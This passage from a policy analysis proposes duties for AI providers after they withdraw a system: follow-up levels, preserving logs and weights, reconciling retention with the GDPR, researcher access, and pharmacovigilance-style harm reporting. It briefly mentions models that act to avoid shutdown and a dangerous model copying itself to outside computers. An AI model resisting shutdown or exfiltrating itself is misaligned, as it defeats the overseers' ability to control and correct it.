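An authority could use the same logic for AI, or a provider could apply it voluntarily. Decisions about follow-up depend on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people were exposed and how old they were, how late the harm might appear, and whether anyone else would notice it.

The first question is how severe the harm could be, because the answer may be enough to decide whether follow-up is needed. If the worst plausible result is a few wasted hours, the provider can keep its records without following up with former users.

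The purpose of follow-up depends partly on whether the harm can be reversed. Officials can reopen benefits claims that were refused because of a faulty score, so the purpose there is to find everyone affected. When a chatbot's users have died by suicide, follow-up can only help former users who are still at risk, and perhaps users of its successor, which is a good reason to begin early.

The number of people exposed determines how much harm to expect and what kind of follow-up makes sense. At the rate assumed for the chatbot, a system with 200 users would probably not have seriously harmed anyone. A statistical study of 200 people would be useless, but the provider could call them all. Age matters because children have longer to live with an injury, and parents and doctors can easily mistake its first signs for ordinary adolescence.

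The length of follow-up depends on how long harm takes to appear, and for AI systems there will often be little evidence about that. The FDA advises gene-therapy companies that do not know whether a product persists in the body either to assume that it does or to run tests. AI providers could likewise start with the longer plausible period and shorten it as evidence comes in. They will find shortening harder to justify, because a gene-therapy company can test for the vector each year until it is no longer detectable, but no test shows that a year of conversation with an AI system has stopped affecting someone.

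The last consideration is whether anyone else would notice the harm and connect it to the system. A bank whose software fails will look for the cause, but a doctor who sees a depressed 19-year-old may never learn that she confided in a chatbot at 15.

### Three levels of duty

The answers lead to one of three levels of duty, each of which includes the duties above it in the table.

| Level | What it involves | When it is enough |
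|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Preserve documents, a history of versions and dates, and whatever investigators would need | Serious harm is implausible |
| Keep a reporting channel | Staff an address for reports from users and others, and assess what arrives | Serious harm is plausible, but someone would probably recognise it |
| Actively follow people | Contact exposed people or check their files, even if nobody complains | Serious harm is plausible, and people would probably miss it or not connect it with the system |

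The FDA rejected a similar approach for medical devices. Two commenters on its 2002 rule wanted a "two-tier" system, in which a manufacturer would first collect general information about complications and do a deeper study only if that information raised a specific question. The FDA replied that the proposal assumed nothing was known about complications and would burden manufacturers with collecting data nobody had shown a need for. That was reasonable for devices, because the FDA already received reports of their problems. Most AI systems have no comparable flow of reports, so the assumption is closer to the truth for them. An authority would use the less burdensome lower levels of monitoring to find out whether it had a question worth a study. Active follow-up should still require a specific question, as it does under Part 822.

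The invented chatbot belongs at the highest level because the harm could include death, a tenth of the regular users were minors, and hardly anyone else would connect a late problem with the chatbot. The provider should check on users in the first weeks and then contact them yearly for five years, until the youngest turn 18. An authority can then decide whether the results justify continuing. A well-chosen sample of the one million users would be enough for the yearly contact, as long as everyone else could still use the reporting channel.

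For a retired coding model that wrote software for companies, a reporting channel would normally be enough. The worst harm it leaves behind is probably security flaws in programs that are still running. These flaws can do serious damage years later, but the owners can test and repair the programs, and security researchers look for flaws regardless of who or what wrote the code. The provider usually can't identify the people at risk, since they are its customers' customers. It should keep the channel open for as long as much of the code is likely to remain in use, perhaps with a review every three years. If reports showed that the model had repeatedly written the same dangerous flaw, the provider would have to begin active follow-up by contacting its customers.

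A retired benefits-scoring system also needs active follow-up, because losing an income is serious and people who were refused may never have heard of the system. Here, evidence of the harm is already in the benefits office's files, so the office should do the follow-up by reopening the decisions that relied on a faulty score. The work is done when the office has checked every affected decision, corrected the wrong ones and told the people concerned. A time limit would make little sense, since this might take six months or six years.

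### Would companies stop withdrawing systems?

The main objection is that a duty triggered by withdrawal would penalise companies for withdrawing. Suppose follow-up costs $10 per user. Closing the chatbot would then cost its provider $10 million, while keeping it online would cost nothing extra. A provider with doubts about the chatbot's safety would have a reason to leave it running, perhaps with a small team and little maintenance.

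The provider could also quietly replace the model and keep the name, as OpenAI routinely does with "chat-latest". Formally, it would then have withdrawn nothing.

A better rule would base the duty on how many people have used the system, starting at launch. The provider in the example would owe $10 million for its million users whether or not it closed the chatbot, and $1 million more for every further 100,000 users. Closing a doubtful system would then save money. Providers could also no longer avoid the duty by silently replacing a system, if the duty covered each version and the people who used it. Device law already works at this level of detail. A surveillance plan has to list the model numbers, and a device's identifier distinguishes the specific version.

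Part 822 comes fairly close to this. An order can arrive before or during sales, and a manufacturer that stops selling remains bound by it. Essure's order came almost three years before sales ended, and Bayer still withdrew the device. One case proves little, especially since Bayer was also facing lawsuits and low sales. But the recruiting figures also support starting early, because it is far easier to enrol people while they are still using a product. A chatbot provider could use the app to invite users to join a study, but a year after the shutdown it might have only old email addresses.

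Imposing the duty at launch also has drawbacks. The FDA acknowledged in 2002 that the possibility of an order might influence a manufacturer's decision to enter a market, and the duty could similarly deter a small AI company. Most systems would need only records or a reporting channel, which would reduce this effect but not remove it. The duty would also depend on a forecast made at launch, which someone would have to revise as evidence arrived.

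Some of the cost would still fall at shutdown, because distress at losing a system begins then and providers would have to check for it. Exempting companies from these checks would be a mistake, but requiring the same checks whenever a provider replaces a model that many users rely on would weaken the incentive to avoid them. A provider could not then escape the checks by swapping models instead of closing the service. The checks would also last weeks rather than years, so they should be a small part of the total cost.

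### When follow-up may stop

Active follow-up of people can reasonably end when all of the following are true:

- the expected latency has passed for the last person exposed, as well as for the first;
- enough people stayed in touch for the study to have found the harm it was looking for;
- no signal, meaning a pattern that suggests the system may cause a harm, is still awaiting investigation;
- no copies of the system are still exposing new people, or someone is following those people separately;
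- an authority independent of the provider has agreed and published its reasons.

The condition about staying in touch with former users is the easiest to neglect. If a study has lost half its participants and found no harm, the harmed people may be among those who left, so a provider shouldn't be able to end follow-up by losing contact with its former users.

Follow-up may end too early because someone chose a convenient number of years, as would have happened with a three-year Essure study. It can also fall short without any decision to stop, when a study enrolls too few people. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 on condition that the manufacturer run a long safety study. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that only 21 of the planned 300 patients had enrolled by autumn 2025. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified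 dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the things the study was supposed to examine. An AI authority should set providers deadlines for enrolling a given number of people, and act when a provider misses them.

Indefinite follow-up also does harm. Each year it continues, the provider keeps intimate conversations that someone could steal, and some people are reminded again of a period they would prefer to forget. It also uses money and staff that could go to a more recent system. The FDA accepts this argument for gene therapy, allowing companies to propose a shorter period to spare patients and sponsors unnecessary burden.

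Monitoring will often continue only because nobody has formally ended it. Under section 822.28, a manufacturer that asks to stop surveillance must continue until the FDA answers, and the FDA can be slow. CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry*, drawing on a report by Congress's audit office, states that between 2020 and 2024 the FDA was late 73.9% of the time in formally ending recalls that manufacturers had reported as complete. Recalls are not surveillance studies, but similar delays could keep a finished AI study open for no purpose. An authority could have, say, 90 days to answer a provider's request. If it missed the deadline, the provider could stop contacting people but would have to keep the records and the reporting channel until the answer came.

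Outsiders should also be able to tell when follow-up has ended. The FDA's status labels for follow-up studies treat "terminated" as final and give an interim label to a study whose manufacturer has only stopped selling the device. Even so, the FDA's patient page on Essure describes the five-year follow-up as ongoing, while ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial registry entry, *Study to Assess Outcomes in Women*, lists the study as completed with 990 participants. A woman who still has the implant cannot tell from these two pages whether anyone is still studying women like her.

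## Saving the evidence at shutdown and giving investigators access

Keeping records is the lightest follow-up duty, but even that fails if a provider deletes the wrong ones in the first month after a shutdown. Suppose that three years after the invented chatbot closes, a mother reports that her son developed an eating disorder at 15, when he was talking to the chatbot about food every night. An investigator would have to find out which version he used, what instructions the provider had given it, what he wrote and what it replied. This information is in different records, which more than one company may hold.

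### What an investigator would need

| Record | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | How often would the system have given a dangerous reply in the same situation? |
| System prompts (the provider's standing instructions to the model) and settings | Did the behaviour come from the model or from the way the provider set it up? |
| Safety filters, the separate programs that block or flag messages | Did a safeguard fail, or was there none? |
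| Dates of every change to the above | Which version did this person use on a given day? |
| Logs of conversations or decisions | What did the system tell this person, or decide about her? |
| Complaints and the provider's replies | Had anyone warned the provider, and when? |
| Internal tests | Did the provider know about the fault before users met it? |

Conversation logs are the best evidence about one person, and the weights are the best evidence about the system. Suppose a mother is worried by a chatbot's reply to her son. With both the log and the weights, an investigator can load the version he used, add that month's system prompt, feed in his conversation up to that reply, and generate the next reply a thousand times. The replies will vary because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If 300 of them encourage him to eat less, the system had a general fault. If only one does,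 such replies are rare, although a one-in-a-thousand reply would still reach many people among a million regular users. The investigator can't tell which is the case from the log alone, and without the log she has to guess what he typed. Some companion chatbots also store notes about each user between conversations, and the provider must save those too, since the model received them as input.

A lawsuit over ChatGPT shows why dates matter. Newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI had at some point added a filter to block such copying, so logs from before and after that date could give very different answers. In March 2026 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to produce 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP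 Suit* (2026). If the chatbot's provider added a self-harm filter in the fourteenth month, an average over the full two years would hide how bad the first thirteen months were.

Records must also stay readable. News Plaintiffs (2026), the group of publishers in the ChatGPT case that includes The New York Times, allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations after the first suit, which made them unsearchable. They also quote a letter in which OpenAI said it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false". Whoever is right, a provider should document every field in its logs and have an outsider try to search them before its engineers leave.

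### What companies keep now

How long OpenAI keeps a conversation depends on the product. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) states that the company erases a chat from its systems within 30 days after an ordinary ChatGPT user deletes it. For businesses that build their own products on its models, it automatically removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. Some of these businesses have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never logs the content.

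This matters for the invented chatbot because its provider built it on another company's model. If the supplier follows similar rules, it has the model's weights but no conversations older than a month. The provider has the conversations but not the weights, so neither company could reconstruct the boy's case alone. The provider's supply contract should therefore require the supplier to preserve the exact model version and give notice before destroying it.

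Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic called this a low-cost step. Keeping models available to the public costs much more, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer. The company also promised to write a report on each retired model's deployment, including an interview with the model. Its reasons were research on past models, users' attachment to them, safety risks from models that act to avoid shutdown and, more speculatively, the models' own welfare. The commitment does not cover preserving complaints or system prompts for people investigating injuries.

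Anthropic later went further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. The company said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it was not promising the same for other models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps already went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company exists, and no outside body enforces it.

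Some models may be too dangerous to keep. *On model weight preservation* considers a model that turns out to be dangerously good at, say, designing biological weapons. Keeping its weights might be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or the model could copy itself to outside computers. These risks may well be reason enough to destroy such a model. They are a much weaker reason to destroy a companion chatbot, whose danger lay in long conversations with vulnerable people and whose weights would give a thief little that he could not get legally. A provider that wants to destroy weights for safety reasons should first get a regulator's agreement and let independent testers record how the model behaves.

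### Frimpong's shutdown protocol

Frimpong proposes a thirteen-step procedure, numbered from 0, for keeping the right files. Each step comes with evidence an auditor could ask to see.

| Step | Task | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Define what triggers withdrawal and record the decision | Decision memo, signed authorisation |
| 1 | Freeze the record of the system's decisions | Archive of outputs, decision logs |
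| 2 | Document what the system was for and where people used it | Intended-use statement, list of user roles |
| 3 | Review incidents and near misses | Incident register, summary of root causes |
| 4 | Check whether its outputs contaminated other data | Report tracing where data came from |
| 5 | Check for routines that still assume the system exists | Comparison of procedures before and after |
| 6 | Check whether staff lost skills | Interviews, training gaps |
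| 7 | Check for lost trust and unfair exclusion | Grievance records, inclusion audit |
| 8 | Let people challenge past decisions | Appeals channel, closure report |
| 9 | Assign responsibility for the remaining risk | Named officer, ownership statement |
| 10 | Carry out repairs | Register of corrective actions |
| 11 | Tell the public what went wrong and what changed | Public notice, stakeholder briefings |
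| 12 | Keep the lessons | Review report, revised procurement clauses |

Step 1 matters most because no later step can recover what it fails to save. Frimpong asks for an archive of the system's outputs, decision logs, a history of its alerts, a timeline from each decision to the action that followed, and snapshots of the data. Suppose a benefits program gave an applicant a risk score of 82 on 3 March, an official refused her claim on 5 March, and her payments stopped on 1 April. The archive preserves the score, and the decision log connects it with the refusal. An investigator can see from the timeline that the official acted after receiving the score, and how soon the applicant lost her income. The snapshot preserves the data the office held about her on 3 March. If that data included a wrong address that somebody has since corrected, nobody could explain the score from the current file.

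The freeze on deletion should begin when the organisation decides on the shutdown. Until then, routine deletion continues, and if records are deleted after 30 days, each day of delay can erase another day of them. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A developer whose product ran on the model, and who relied on OpenAI's logs, would have lost another two weeks of them by waiting until the last day.

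For step 9, Frimpong wants a named responsible officer, a chart of who does each task and who answers for it, a statement of ownership and, where the law requires it, notice to the regulator. After a shutdown the project team breaks up, and the vendor, the managers and the data suppliers can each refer a complainant to the others. A named officer gives the complainant one person to write to. Step 9 is too late to name the officer, though, because someone must have the authority to stop routine deletion at step 1. The organisation should appoint the officer before the freeze and provide for a successor in case the officer leaves.

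The named officer needs a budget and the power to reopen cases, because naming somebody does not ensure that the work gets done. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a parliamentary committee found that the tax authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. According to government reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments.

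The invented chatbot's provider could complete all thirteen steps of the protocol and still leave investigators unable to test the chatbot. Frimpong's list of evidence includes the system's outputs and a description of the model, but not the model itself or its system prompts.

### Writing evidence against oneself

Frimpong raises the main objection to the protocol in the paper that proposes it. Organisations whose systems have failed avoid assigning blame because doing so exposes them to lawsuits and bad publicity. Under the protocol, they would name a responsible person and document the failure, producing the evidence most likely to hurt them. A company that did this voluntarily would also put itself at a disadvantage to less candid competitors. Frimpong concludes that voluntary adoption is unlikely to spread.

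The proposed remedy combines outside enforcement with protection for candid disclosure. Regulators could enforce the protocol, or large buyers such as banks, health systems and government agencies could refuse to sign contracts with vendors that reject it. The protection would follow the model of aviation, where people can report errors without facing certain legal consequences. Frimpong wants it for steps 1, 3 and 9. Without that protection, the organisations that adopt the protocol will be those with the least to hide.

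Buyers could plausibly enforce this for benefits software or hiring tools. A companion chatbot has no institutional buyer, so a regulator, or perhaps the app stores, would have to enforce it.

Protecting step 1 would be a mistake if it stopped injured people from using the frozen records in court, since those records are the only evidence many of them could ever get. It would be better to protect the organisation's analysis and leave the underlying records open to claimants. A US federal law of 2005 makes a similar division for hospitals, shielding certain analyses of medical errors from use in lawsuits but not the patient's own medical record. On this approach, an AI provider could write a frank incident review under step 3 without having to hand it to opposing lawyers, and a court could not treat the naming of an officer under step 9 as an admission of fault. Claimants would still have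 access to the logs, version history and complaints.

### Deleted conversations and the right to erasure

Keeping conversations for investigators conflicts with people's right to have them deleted. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can require a company to erase data about them in many situations. The company may refuse if it needs the data for legal claims, to meet a duty under EU or national law, or for scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. None of these exceptions clearly covers a provider that keeps a million people's conversations in case some of those people turn out to have been harmed.

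In the ChatGPT case, the court put preserving logs ahead of users' deletion requests. In January 2025 the newspapers asked Judge Wang to stop OpenAI deleting logs. She refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say it would. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if users had requested the deletion or privacy laws might require it. The two-page order had no end date.

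The order covered far more than the newspapers' articles. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it included supposedly temporary chats and data from paying developers. It did not cover OpenAI's products for large companies and universities, or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by calling for an "AI privilege", comparable to the confidentiality people have with a lawyer or doctor.

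The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save new data. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from that duty as of 26 September 2025, but required it to keep what it had already set aside. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK for privacy reasons, and added continued preservation for certain selected accounts.

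In October 2025 OpenAI said it still held limited data from April to September 2025. The company kept this data in a separate secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and could use it only to meet legal obligations. It said it would not hand the data to the newspapers or the court "at this time". The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in the weeks before the order had not yet passed their 30-day deletion window. The 20 million conversations the newspapers eventually received were a different set. OpenAI drew them at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

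The locked store may happen to be valuable evidence about GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for most of those months, and the store should include chats users deleted that no longer exist anywhere else. Sam Nelson, whose parents are suing over the drug advice he received, died during that period. But a copyright dispute determined what OpenAI kept, and the users whose deleted chats are in the store never agreed to their use in research on harm.

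A planned archive could keep the useful features of this arrangement, such as separate storage, limited access and a narrow purpose, and add an end date and a choice for users. Before the invented chatbot closes, its provider should offer all users a copy of their conversations and ask whether to delete the originals or place them in a research archive for the five years of follow-up. If a user does not answer, the provider could seal the conversations for one year, so that people who notice a harm late can still get them, and then delete the text. For the remaining four years, it would keep only a record of which versions each person used, when and how much. If someone reports an injury or brings a claim, the provider would preserve that person's records until the matter ends. A parent would have to agree for a minor, and the provider could use the yearly contact to ask the young person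 again at 18.

This would need legislation, because without a legal duty a provider has weak grounds for keeping even the short usage record once someone asks for erasure. People may delete the conversations that shamed or frightened them most, so an archive that respects deletion will probably understate harm, but that is better than keeping those conversations against their wishes. If 100,000 users agreed to join and resembled the other users, the archive would include about 100 of the 1,000 who were seriously harmed, enough for an investigator to look for common features in their conversations.

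### Routes to the data

#### Regulators and courts

A regulator can demand material that a company would never publish. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. This could let officials run the model behind the chatbot, which is the best way to find out how often it gave dangerous replies, but they could not learn from the model what happened to its users. The power exists to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and it is uncertain whether the Office could use it for a model that its maker has already retired. Officials may also keep what they find confidential.

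Court discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, gives the parties access to internal documents and sworn testimony. It can reveal what a company knew, which log analysis cannot. For example, the news plaintiffs suing OpenAI say they learned from the second deposition of an OpenAI witness that by June 2023 the company had compiled 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They accuse OpenAI of telling the court for two years that it could not readily search its logs.

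Discovery is also slow, and what it yields depends on the dispute. The New York Times sued in December 2023. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a start. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones, and that Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. The first delivery, in December 2025, contained 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". A more readable one arrived on 22 January 2026, more than two years after the suit began. According to the publishers, OpenAI had by then replaced about 10% of the chosen conversations, partly because it had deleted the originals.

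Handing over user conversations can intrude on privacy more than the evidence justifies. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argues that, by the publishers' own figures, only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations in the sample (0.001% to 0.006%) might support their claim that ChatGPT repeats articles word for word. Public-health researchers would learn little from a sample selected for such a purpose, and a settlement can end a case before any findings become public.

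#### Vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online services, gives independent researchers a way to get a company's internal data without a lawsuit. A national authority checks their qualifications, funding and data security, and can then require a platform to provide data for studying systemic risks, including risks to minors and to mental health. These risks are relevant to companion chatbots, but the article applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot does not do. A chatbot that also searches the web might qualify as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search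 function in 2025, well above the threshold. The invented chatbot, with one million regular users and no search function, would be excluded by both its size and its type of service.

#### Bringing the researcher to the data

In a secure research environment, approved researchers analyse records on a controlled system and can take away only checked results. They can read whole conversations, follow one person over months and test ideas that nobody had when the archive was set up. How well this works depends on who runs the system. OpenAI gave the publishers access to its training data in a "sandbox" in a single, tightly controlled room in San Francisco. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and of searches that OpenAI shut down. Later, they say, its engineers erased all their programs and search results from one of the machines. Researchers studying harm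 from a company's product should not have to rely on that company's computers.

The FDA's Sentinel system, fully launched in 2016 after a pilot, analyzes health data without gathering the records in one place. Insurers and health systems keep their data behind their own firewalls in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same analysis program, and they run it and generally return only totals. The FDA can, for instance, compare how often patients taking each of two drugs were later admitted to hospital with bleeding. Congress lets the FDA order a drug company to run a new safety study only if the agency finds that Sentinel and ordinary side-effect reports would not be enough.

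A system like Sentinel for chatbots could count how many minors wrote about self-harm each month, before and after a change of version. The comparison is limited, though, because Sentinel's partners have no stake in whether a drug looks safe, whereas a chatbot's logs usually belong to the company under investigation. OpenAI's offer to run its own search raises much the same problem. Sentinel also uses medical records, which contain diagnoses. Chat logs show what people wrote while they used the product, and almost nothing about what happened to them after it was withdrawn. To find out how former users are doing, an investigator would have to link their use of the chatbot to their health records. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, warn in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

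Privacy-preserving summaries reveal the least about individuals. In Anthropic's tool Clio, a model summarises each conversation and removes identifying details, then groups similar summaries and drops groups that contain too few people. An analyst might learn that 2% of late-night conversations concerned eating, but not what happened to a particular user, and a rare harm might disappear with the small groups. The summaries will also contain any mistakes the summarising model makes, which matters if the same company made that model and the withdrawn system. They are useful for deciding what to investigate but are poor proof.

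#### Access for the invented chatbot

Before closing the service, the provider should transfer its archive to an independent custodian such as a university or a public health institute. The custodian would answer routine questions by running approved programs on the archive and publishing the totals, as in Sentinel. It would also publish each program so that others could check it. Summaries would help researchers decide which questions to ask. If the totals suggested a problem, approved researchers could read the conversations of consenting users in the custodian's secure environment. The model supplier would keep the weights and run tests on the regulator's instructions while the custodian's staff watched, so it would not have to hand over the model. Former users could get their own records directly, and the parents of a user who had died could get that user's records.

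Court discovery would still be available for individual claims, which often depend on what the company knew. It cannot be the main route to evidence, since it begins only after someone has recognised an injury and sued. In the mother's case, the custodian would first need her son's agreement, because he would be an adult by then. It could then give them his conversations if he had joined the archive, or the chatbot versions he used and the dates if he had never answered. If he had chosen deletion, nobody could establish what the chatbot told him, but the supplier could still test how that version talked to other 15-year-olds about food.

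## Collecting reports of harm after withdrawal: the pharmacovigilance model

An archive helps only if somebody suspects that the chatbot did harm and has somewhere to report it. Drug regulators have collected reports of suspected harm from medicines since the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide was found to cause severe birth defects. Doctors and patients can report a suspicion without having to prove it, and analysts look for patterns across the reports. Regulators call this spontaneous reporting, and much of pharmacovigilance depends on it.

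### From a suspicion to a signal

Suppose a patient's skin blisters a week after she starts a new drug. In the EU, she or her doctor can report it to the national medicines agency or to the company. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI* (2014) requires companies to consider reports from patients as well as doctors. The patient doesn't need to be sure the drug was the cause, because every spontaneous report counts as a suspected reaction unless the reporter specifically rules the drug out.

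A report is valid if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspected reaction and at least one suspected drug. The patient's initials or age can be enough to make them identifiable. Stricter requirements would exclude reports from people who don't have medical records to hand.

The company then has 15 days to report a serious reaction, such as one that kills or hospitalizes the patient, and 90 days to report any other. The reports go to EudraVigilance, the EU's database, which according to EMA's *EudraVigilance* also takes serious cases from outside the European Economic Area. In the United States, patients and doctors can report reactions to the manufacturer or directly to the FDA. The manufacturer has 15 days to forward reports of serious reactions that the drug's label does not mention, and the FDA stores the reports in its FAERS database.

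Analysts search these databases for signals. Software first picks out drugs for which one reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports. People then read the individual cases to check whether the timing fits, whether another illness or drug could explain the reaction, and whether it faded when the patient stopped treatment. If the suspicion remains, regulators can ask for more data, order a study, change the label or take the drug off the market.

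Age and sex can matter a great deal at this stage. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in some people after COVID-19 vaccination. It looked like a general problem at first, and researchers found only later, from reports to the US vaccine database VAERS, that it seemed to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed this sooner by breaking the reports down by demographic group as they arrived. A chatbot that harmed mainly 14-year-olds would be just as easy to misjudge if nobody recorded users' ages.

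### Delayed and end-of-use reactions

Pharmacologists often sort adverse reactions into types lettered A to F. Type A reactions follow from the drug's normal action and increase with the dose, like bleeding on a blood thinner, while type B reactions are unpredictable, like an allergy. The most relevant types after a withdrawal are D (delayed), such as a cancer that appears years after chemotherapy, and E (end of use), such as chest pain in a heart patient who suddenly stops taking beta blockers.

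Someone with an end-of-use reaction took the drug recently and knows its name, while someone with a delayed reaction may have forgotten the drug, changed doctors and lost the packaging. Doctors usually look for a reaction that fades when the patient stops the drug, but end-of-use reactions begin after the patient stops. Doctors can restart the drug to check whether stopping it caused the reaction, but a retired chatbot's users usually can't go back to it.

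For a chatbot, reports of end-of-use harm would arrive in the first weeks, mixed with ordinary complaints about the closure. Whoever reads the messages would have to distinguish complaints such as "I miss it" from possible reports of harm such as "I haven't slept since Tuesday."

### What drug companies owe after a withdrawal

Under EU guidance, if regulators suspend a drug's marketing authorisation, the company must continue to collect reports and submit them on the usual deadlines. If the authorisation is withdrawn or revoked, the former holder "is encouraged to continue to collect spontaneous reports" from within the EU. This is not a legal duty, since EMA uses "shall" for legal requirements and "should" for its own guidance. EMA encourages it because reactions can appear late and people sometimes report old cases.

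That wording comes from the 2014 version, which EMA replaced with a second revision in 2017, but the position seems to have stayed the same. In December 2021, the Icelandic Medicines Agency cited the same section of the module in *How long is there an obligation to continue collection and submission of*. It also said that companies "are encouraged" to collect reports, whether or not the licence has been withdrawn, and that they should send them to EMA.

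According to EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026), work on revising Module VI was due to start in 2026, and the current version applies in the meantime. The revision is meant to bring in new international definitions, which do not specifically concern withdrawn drugs, but it is also an opportunity to turn the encouragement into a duty.

*Minimum requirements for the quality systems for the performance of pharmacovigilance activities*, a chapter of a 2012 EU regulation, legally requires companies to keep safety data on a drug for at least ten years after its authorisation ends. Applied to the invented chatbot, this rule would protect records for two years longer after the shutdown than the EU AI Act's rule on technical documents.

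The US duty to report adverse reactions depends on whether the company still holds an approval. Section 314.80 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to companies with an approved application, so a company that stops selling a drug but keeps the approval must continue to report. Once the FDA has withdrawn the approval, the wording no longer clearly covers the former holder. Companies must keep records of the reactions they know about for ten years.

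The EU and US systems lose little when a company stops taking part, because people can still report to regulators. EU member states must run a system for collecting reports of drug reactions on their territory, and Americans can still write to the FDA about a drug that left the market years ago. AI has no equivalent channel, so if a chatbot's provider stops answering its email, no agency is responsible for taking the report.

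### Working out a reporting ratio

The simplest statistic for finding a signal is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of one product's reports that mention an outcome divided by the share for other products. If a database holds 200 reports on a retired model and 2,000 on other models, the ratio for self-harm is the share of the 200 that mention it divided by the share of the 2,000 that do.

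| | Mention self-harm | Do not | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired model | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |
| Other models | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 | 2.5% |

Of the model's 200 reports, 20 mention self-harm. That is 10%, compared with 2.5% for other models, so the ratio is 4. At the other models' rate, 5 of the 200 would mention it. A common rule of thumb in drug safety flags a combination of drug and side effect for review if there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, is at least 4. Here chi-squared is about 31, so somebody should read the 20 reports.

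The ratio of 4 does not mean that the retired model's users were four times as likely to harm themselves, because the calculation leaves out the number of users. Suppose the retired model had 1 million users and the others 2.5 million. Both groups would then have sent in 20 reports of self-harm per million users. The ratio would still be 4, because the retired model's users sent fewer reports per user about everything else. Dividing the reports by the number of users would not give the risk either, since nobody knows what fraction of harmed people report.

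### How a withdrawal distorts the reports

Closing a product changes which complaints people send. Suppose that during the retired model's last year the database received 800 reports on it, 600 of them about slow replies and billing and 20 about self-harm. Self-harm would make up 2.5% of the total, and the ratio would be 1. After the shutdown, the complaints about slow replies and billing stop. If there are again 20 reports of self-harm the next year, but only 200 reports in total, the ratio rises to 4, although the harm has not changed. It would fall back to 1 if another 600 people wrote to say that they missed the model. Analysts can avoid much of this distortion by counting only reports about health, for the retired model and the others alike.

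Publicity and lawsuits push the ratio up. If 30 more former users reported self-harm after a court case made the news, 50 of 230 reports would mention self-harm and the ratio would be almost 9. Some of the new reports might describe real harm that people had not previously connected with the model, while others might come from people who would have blamed something else a month earlier. The removal reports on Essure had the same weakness because most of them came from lawsuits.

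EMA requires companies to handle reports that arise from class actions as spontaneous reports, although under the 2014 guideline a company that received a very large batch could ask for 30 days instead of 15 to submit the serious ones. Treating such reports the same way is sensible for AI too, provided that each report includes what prompted it. Analysts could then calculate the ratio with and without the reports that followed a news story. They also have to remove duplicates, since a parent, a doctor and a lawyer may all report the same death.

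Fading attention reduces reporting, which is a bigger problem for delayed harm. Doctors stop thinking about a drug they no longer prescribe, and new doctors may never have heard of it. Three years after a chatbot closes, an absence of reports could mean that nobody is being harmed or that nobody remembers where to report it. The number of reports is hard to interpret unless somebody has recently reminded former users that the reporting channel exists.

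### What AI has instead

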